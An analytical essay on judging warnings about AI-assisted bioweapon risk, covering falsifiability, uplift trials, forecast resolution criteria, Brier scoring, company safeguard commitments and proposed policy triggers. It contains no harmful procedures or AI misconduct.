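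The official could also redefine the capability and say the warning came true because chatbots now beat virologists on written tests. But the warning was about novices making a virus, and beginners using mid-2025 models mostly failed at much easier laboratory work. In the real debate, people do a milder version of this when they treat a model that has passed a developer's threshold as fulfilling Amodei's stricter forecast. Redefinition can also have the opposite effect if a developer raises its threshold, because an ability that would have counted as present under the old rules could then seem to be missing.

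The official could also replace the harm claim with the capability claim. Nobody has killed thousands of people, but the official now says the warning was only ever about what chatbots could do. This defence is fair for Amodei's written testimony, which was about technical ability from the start, but not for the invented official, who predicted deaths. Journalists and senators did the opposite when they turned Amodei's claim about ability into a prediction of attacks, which made his forecast look worse than it was.

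Finally, the official could say both that the chatbots weren't capable yet and that safeguards prevented the attack. These explanations conflict, because if a chatbot couldn't help with an attack, its filters had nothing to stop. Both can be true only if the chatbot was somewhat useful, or if each explains a different year or model, in which case the official should say which. Someone who can switch between them never has to admit the warning was wrong. They can treat an attack as proof of the warning, a quiet year with a strong model as proof that safeguards work, and a quiet year with a weak model as "not yet".

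The year 2000 computer bug shows how long this kind of argument can last. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only two digits of the year, and the predicted breakdowns mostly did not happen. People have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. The useful evidence is what happened to the computers that nobody repaired. The AI equivalent of those computers is a model with its safeguards removed, or an open-weight model that never had effective ones.

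None of these moves is dishonest in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that scientists keep a theory after a failed prediction when they have no better theory, and that they may change a supporting assumption to save it. He insisted that the change lead to new predictions that could also fail. An official who says "The capability came later than I thought" meets this standard by also predicting what a trial in 2027 should find. Without that prediction, the change only protects the official from being proved wrong.

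### The sceptic's version

Sceptics can make their own position just as hard to refute. The simplest way is to treat a few quiet years as proof that a warning was wrong. If an epidemic has roughly a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, even ten years without one would be little evidence against the warning. Sceptics can also judge a forecast before its date. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation did this in April 2024, when it answered Amodei with tests of 2023 models, fifteen months before the period he had forecast began.

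A more tempting way to make a claim impossible to refute is to reject each new test as it arrives. When models beat virologists on multiple-choice questions, the sceptic says that answering questions isn't laboratory work. When people with AI write better attack plans, the sceptic says that a plan isn't a weapon. If a trial one day shows beginners finishing the hard laboratory tasks, the sceptic can point out that the researchers used harmless materials and supplied the equipment. These objections are all correct, and some are important. But together they leave the sceptic in the same position as the official, because no experiment that an ethics board would allow could change the verdict.

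A sceptic can avoid this by saying beforehand what result would settle the question. Those who said in 2023 that a lack of hands-on skill would hold novices back made a testable prediction, and the 2025 trial with 153 participants mostly supported it. They should change their minds if a repeat with newer models comes out differently. The forecasters who predicted that trial's results did something similar by saying how much their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise if novices with AI did much better.

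In Popper's terms, the sceptic's strongest claim, "No novice will ever make a dangerous virus with AI's help", is bolder than the undated warning, because one clear case would refute it. But the sceptic can explain away even a clear case by saying that the novice was unusually gifted, or would have managed with a search engine. The second excuse may well be true of any single person, because uplift can only be measured by comparing groups. It becomes an evasion if the sceptic also dismisses the group trials.

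### Tests for a fair "not yet"

"Not yet" deserves belief when the warner has left some way for it to be wrong. Four questions help to establish that.

Anyone warning of misuse should say in advance how soon they expect it. Without a time frame, "not yet" can't be distinguished from "never", and a date added after the misuse fails to appear only describes what has already happened.

A claim that a warning was merely early should rest on independent evidence that the models lacked the capability during the quiet period. The absence of attacks doesn't count, because that is what "not yet" is supposed to explain. It is circular to reason that nobody attacked, so the models must have been too weak, so the warning was merely early. Independent evidence can come from trials that measure uplift, preferably run with the safeguards off and by people with no stake in the warning.

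For "not yet" to be a reasonable defense, the warner's interim predictions should have come true. If the theory is that models gain dangerous ability as they grow, then each generation should help testers with dangerous tasks more than the last. Such progress doesn't prove that the final step will come, but getting the intermediate steps right is a reason for some patience with a theory, as it was with Bohr's and hafnium.

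The warner should also be less confident after the miss, unless new evidence makes up for it. The fall may be small, as it was for the person waiting 1,000 days who had seen only 500 of them. But if no outcome would lower the warner's confidence, the warner is ignoring the evidence.

Here are the answers for two of the 2023 warnings, supposing that someone now defends each as premature.

| Question | Russell and Bengio: AI can already help people misuse biology | Amodei: AI may supply all the missing steps of a biological attack |
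|---|---|---|
| Horizon stated beforehand? | The claim was about the present | Yes, July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Independent evidence that the ability was missing? | Yes for large effects, from RAND; OpenAI's own trial agrees | For novices' laboratory work with mid-2025 models, yes; for 2026 models, nobody has run a comparable trial |
| Interim predictions met? | Neither made a dated one about misuse | Partly: models' knowledge grew quickly, but practical help lagged |
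| Confidence lowered after the miss? | Neither gave a figure that could fall | He gave no figure either |

Anyone who calls Russell and Bengio's claim premature concedes that it was wrong when they made it, at least if they meant that chatbots gave novices substantial help. If later models do provide that help, this will confirm a different claim, the prediction about future models that others such as Amodei made at the time. Russell and Bengio's claim could still be true if they meant only that AI gave some people a little help, because the trials of 2023 models were too small to rule that out.

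Amodei's forecast does much better on these questions. On its widest reading, it hardly needs the "not yet" defence, because three developers stopped ruling out that their models could give dangerous help close to the start of his window. The defence is needed for the stricter reading, in which AI supplies every missing piece to people without expert training. The 2025 laboratory trial makes that defence fair for the models of that summer, but nobody has repeated the trial with the models available when the window closed.

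On the stricter reading, the forecast in Amodei's 2023 written testimony could have been proved wrong in July 2026, when its window closed. Saying "not yet" is now meaningful only with a new date. Amodei wrote in 2026 that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, but because he wrote "may" and gave no year, there is no date by which this newer forecast could be proved wrong.

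## Writing warnings with dates and resolution criteria

Forecasting tournaments avoid vague predictions like Amodei's "may soon follow" by using resolution criteria, which organisers set in advance to decide whether a forecast came true. Someone who issues a warning can write similar criteria in about half a page.

### What to write down

A warning should first state the event, the date, the probability and any condition. The invented official of January 2023 gave all four, but the outcome could still be disputed. Suppose a first-year biology student makes a weakened virus in 2025 with a chatbot's advice and some help from a laboratory technician. The official could say in good faith that the warning had come true, and a critic could in good faith disagree.

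So the official should also name the source that will settle the question, such as a published trial, and someone else to interpret it. Outside judges can work quickly. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. But SecureBio could test only what OpenAI gave it, and whoever judges a warning should ideally be less dependent than that on the person who made it.

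The next part of a warning is the earlier signs that people should see if it is on track. Results from the UK AI Security Institute show what these might look like for a warning about viruses. Models first beat biologists with PhDs on the institute's open-ended questions at the start of 2024. Late that year they began writing laboratory protocols that scored as feasible, and laboratory work has since confirmed some of them. By 2025 the best models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, but they still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used to carry genes, from start to finish. Anyone who had written down those four steps in July 2023, with a date for each, could have learned well before the forecast's deadline whether it was early or late.

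Finally, the official should say what a failed prediction would mean. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did something similar when they said how a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial would change their estimates of a large outbreak. If half of the novices finished the core tasks, for instance, the median estimate would be 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent did. If half finish in a repeat and the forecasters still say 0.3 per cent, everyone will be able to see that they haven't followed their own reasoning.

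### The July 2023 forecast as three questions

Amodei's written testimony combined a claim about knowledge, a substantial probability and a condition about guardrails in one sentence. That sentence is much easier to judge when split into questions due on 25 July 2026, the end of his window. He gave no number for the probability, so the probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Invented forecast | What settles it | Answer |
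|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI developer apply biological safeguards under its own written policy because of a model's abilities? | 60% | The developer's published safety report | Yes |
| Will a controlled trial find that AI makes novices at least five times as likely to complete a hard laboratory task? | 40% | Published results of a trial with an internet-only group | No |
| Will people cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000? | 2% | A finding by the World Health Organization or a national government | No |

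The answer to the first question seems to be yes, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 fourteen months before the deadline. But Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model before it saw the test results, so a strict judge might deny that the model's abilities were the reason. Amodei would also have been forecasting his own company's decision. A better question would exclude the speaker's company, and the answer would still be yes, because OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025.

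The answer is yes only if precautionary classification counts. If the question had required a developer to judge that its model really had the ability, the answer would have been no, because Anthropic first wrote "we judge" on 1 September 2026, five weeks too late. Nobody in 2023 would have thought to distinguish "cannot rule out" from "judge", which is a good reason to have a second person check the question for loopholes.

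The second question needs even more care, because a fivefold gain is possible only on a task that few people manage without AI. In the trial run by Hong and colleagues, 55 per cent of the internet-only group grew human cells, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the gain would have been only 1.8-fold. For all three core tasks together, a fivefold gain would have required about 25 successes among the 77 people with AI, and there were four.

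No later trial seems to change the answer. The fourfold gain on computer tasks and the 4.7-fold odds of writing a workable virus protocol are both below fivefold, and neither result involved laboratory work by the novices. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies could find.

The person who writes the question also has to decide how precise a trial must be to count. If 5 of 20 people succeed with AI and 1 of 20 without, the estimated gain is fivefold. But if AI made no difference and the same six people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least five of them in the AI group about 9 per cent of the time. With enough small trials, somebody will eventually report a fivefold gain by chance. Requiring at least 100 people in each group would make such a false result much less likely.

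A bigger problem is that "no" can mean either that a trial found a smaller gain or that nobody ran one. Here it means some of both, because the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. It would be fairer to ask whether a large trial of models released in the last year of the window would find a fivefold gain, and to void the question if nobody runs one.

Trials are scarce mainly because too few people can run them, not because of the cost. Righetti, writing for METR, puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology test questions. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little more. Righetti suggests about two trials a year, which AI companies could fund jointly or government institutes could run.

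For the third question, public reporting shows no epidemic of that size that began after the hearing and that any government has attributed to human action. The question needs a starting date because Covid-19 was still killing people during those three years, and governments still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory. Without that date, a later finding about its origin could change the answer to yes.

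The question also leaves out AI, so the judge doesn't have to find out what an attacker typed into a chatbot. But this means that a yes wouldn't vindicate a warning about AI, and that a laboratory accident would count. Amodei's written testimony didn't predict an epidemic, and the third question is for people who thought it did.

### Scoring the answers

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

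The invented 60 per cent forecast therefore scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The 40 per cent forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16, and the 2 per cent forecast scores 0.02² = 0.0004. The table compares these forecasts with those of two other invented forecasters, an alarmed one who gives the three events 95, 80 and 20 per cent, and a sceptic who gives each of them 2 per cent.

| Question | Original forecaster | Alarmed forecaster | Sceptic |
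|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards applied (yes) | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.9604 |
| Fivefold gain (no) | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| Epidemic (no) | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The sceptic was almost exactly right on two questions and still comes last, because squaring penalises a confident error heavily. If the judge had read the first question strictly and ruled that the answer was no, the sceptic's average would fall to 0.0004, the original forecaster's would rise to 0.17 and the alarmed forecaster's to 0.53. The reading of one disputed phrase would move the sceptic from last place to first. Three questions are too few to rank anybody, and a score is only as reliable as the resolution criteria behind it.

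Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60 per cent likely has an expected score of 0.24 if they say so (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). Saying 90 per cent to get attention worsens the expected score to 0.33.

The Brier score works badly for rare catastrophes. If the true chance of an epidemic is 2 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.2 per cent scores only 0.0003 worse on average than one who says 2 per cent, although the forecast is ten times too low. Saying 22 per cent when the true chance is 40 per cent is a much smaller relative error, but the penalty is a hundred times as large. This is another reason to make most of a warning's questions about capability and interim signs, where the probabilities are larger and the answers come sooner.

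Parry and colleagues used a related score, designed for forecasts given as ranges, to rank their panel on 12 questions with known outcomes. The top fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent before they saw the trial's results and 0.10 per cent afterwards. The whole panel's medians were 0.3 and 0.2 per cent. Better forecasters may tend to give lower estimates, but 15 people and one trial are too little evidence to establish that.

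### What forecasters and developers already do

People have been asking for numbers since soon after the Senate hearing. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism threat models* (2023) appeared that December. The most developed answer so far is Righetti's conditional forecast. Its condition is that a further tenth of science graduates become able to make influenza virus and write satisfactory attack plans, which a trial and an expert panel like RAND's could test.

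He also asked six specialists and five superforecasters for their estimates. They thought meeting the condition would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, a little below his estimate. Readers can put their own assumptions into an online version of the model, so a sceptic and someone more worried can find which number they disagree about.

Nobody is likely to let hundreds of graduates try to make influenza, so a test would have to use a harmless substitute. Most of Parry and colleagues' respondents thought that success at the 2025 trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to build an influenza virus. That is a judgement, though, and anyone whose warning relies on a substitute should say so before the results arrive.

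An easier option is to collect predictions before a trial reports its results. Righetti found this useful for the 2025 trial, because the forecasts showed that the null result surprised most specialists and superforecasters. Without the forecasts, many people would probably have said they had expected it.

A warning written in words can be scored if it uses the British probability yardstick, which defines "likely" as 55 to 75 per cent. If the event happens, that forecast gets a Brier score between 0.06 and 0.20. "A substantial risk" has no agreed range, so it can't be scored.

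AI companies mostly make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares eight AI companies, lists such policies from five, including Meta and xAI. These commitments include an event and a consequence, but usually no date or probability. A company can therefore keep its promise without saying when it expects a model to reach the threshold.

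The EU has tried to fill that gap. Companies can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign up to the chapter must divide each such risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. Anthropic, for example, judges that its strongest model can help novices make known weapons, so the next estimate for a company in its position would concern novel weapons. Companies must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind their estimates, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with competitors.

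This is the closest thing in law or regulation to a duty to write warnings properly, but it has limits. Companies may give the estimate as a probability distribution, which outsiders could score, or just as a range of dates, which is much harder to prove wrong. The drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules, so the public may not see the estimates. The duty would be much more useful if the AI Office published how past estimates had turned out.

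### Panjabi's three triggers

On 6 October 2026 President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessment and oversight by company boards. Three days later Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, objected that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposed three triggers, each paired with an action.

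| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test AI models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace what the tools produce |
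| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines |

All three concern what people do in the physical world, so a chatbot answering a dangerous question doesn't trigger any of them. That fits the evidence from 2025, when models did much better on tests than at giving people practical help.

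But the first two actions would come too late. Without watermarks or tracing, a DNA supplier will often have no way of knowing that an AI tool produced an ordered sequence, so the second trigger could occur without anyone noticing. Independent testing before release is also one of the main ways to discover that a model solves problems for non-experts. When bird flu killed the girl in Cambodia, Panjabi could ask for emergency-room data because hospitals were already collecting it. Similarly, it would be better to introduce testing and tracing now and reserve the triggers for more drastic steps, such as withdrawing a model.

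Panjabi also gives no dates or probabilities, and "substantially reduced" would need a number. Still, he has said what would change his mind about the danger, which few others who have warned about it have done.

Righetti also argues that a company that waits for a trial to reveal a problem will have no safeguards ready, since filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. He wants companies to decide separately when to start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. His twice-yearly trials depend on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after release, which nobody can do with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

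### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose an official in 2023 had put the chance of a biological attack by 2026 at 10 per cent if companies added no filters and 2 per cent if they did. If the companies then added filters and no attack occurred, the 2 per cent forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0004. The 10 per cent forecast, which persuaded the companies to act, could not be scored because its condition was never met.

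Part of the answer is to forecast things the filters can't change, such as what a model can do with them switched off, or what people do with open-weight models that never had effective filters.

The official should also say in advance what successful prevention would look like. If would-be attackers exist and filters are stopping them, companies should be finding attempts and police should be finding some of the people behind them. Anthropic's five cases from 2026 are evidence that its filters stopped or slowed some worrying research, but all of the users were working scientists. Judged by those cases, a prediction that filters would block many novices was partly wrong.

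Dates and resolution criteria don't measure how many attacks a warning prevented. They only keep the person who issued it from using "my warning worked" as an excuse after every quiet year.

### Secret evidence and movable thresholds

Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, but a warning can often still include measured results. The AI Security Institute keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret, yet it published how much AI improved people's odds of writing a workable virus protocol, with a margin of error. The published result did not reveal how to recover a virus. In 2023 Anthropic could have reported how many of the difficult steps its smaller and larger models managed, without naming the steps.

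If even the totals are sensitive, a company could leave a dated, sealed forecast with a government institute, which would open it after the deadline and announce whether it came true. The NCSC could similarly score its forecasts against classified records and publish only the scores. The public would have to trust the judge rather than the forecaster, whom it has to trust now.

Developers can also rewrite their thresholds, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report at least lists the revisions made since the previous report, and the EU's code requires a similar record of what changed, when and why. A forecaster can exclude later revisions by citing the threshold "as published on 25 July 2023", for example. Companies could still be generous or strict in judging whether a model meets the old wording. Righetti's approach avoids this by defining the threshold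 as the result of a trial that somebody else can run.

### The cost of a missed date

The last objection probably matters most to speakers. An official who names 2026 and is wrong looks foolish, and their next warning may get less attention, while a colleague who said "soon" faces neither problem.

Stating a probability makes a wrong forecast somewhat less embarrassing. Someone who makes twenty forecasts at 60 per cent should expect to be wrong about eight of them, and can say so beforehand. But audiences often treat "60 per cent" as "yes". Publishing forecasts of several events at once, some likely and some not, makes it harder to judge a person by one miss. The Forecasting Research Institute has published two embarrassing sets of forecasts about AI and biology, but both taught people more than a vague statement from the same experts would have.

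Vagueness also hurts the speaker, because listeners fill in the missing parts. Newspapers turned Amodei's forecast about ability into one about attacks, and a senator shortened his two to three years to two. A written date and resolution criteria wouldn't have prevented every misquotation, but he could have pointed to them afterwards. His forecast has held up better than most warnings from 2023, largely because he risked naming a year.

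Institutions could make that risk easier to take. When a witness describes a future danger, a Senate committee could ask for a date, a probability and a source that would show whether the prediction came true, and invite the witness back when the date arrives. Witnesses could decline, but senators could then give their testimony less weight.
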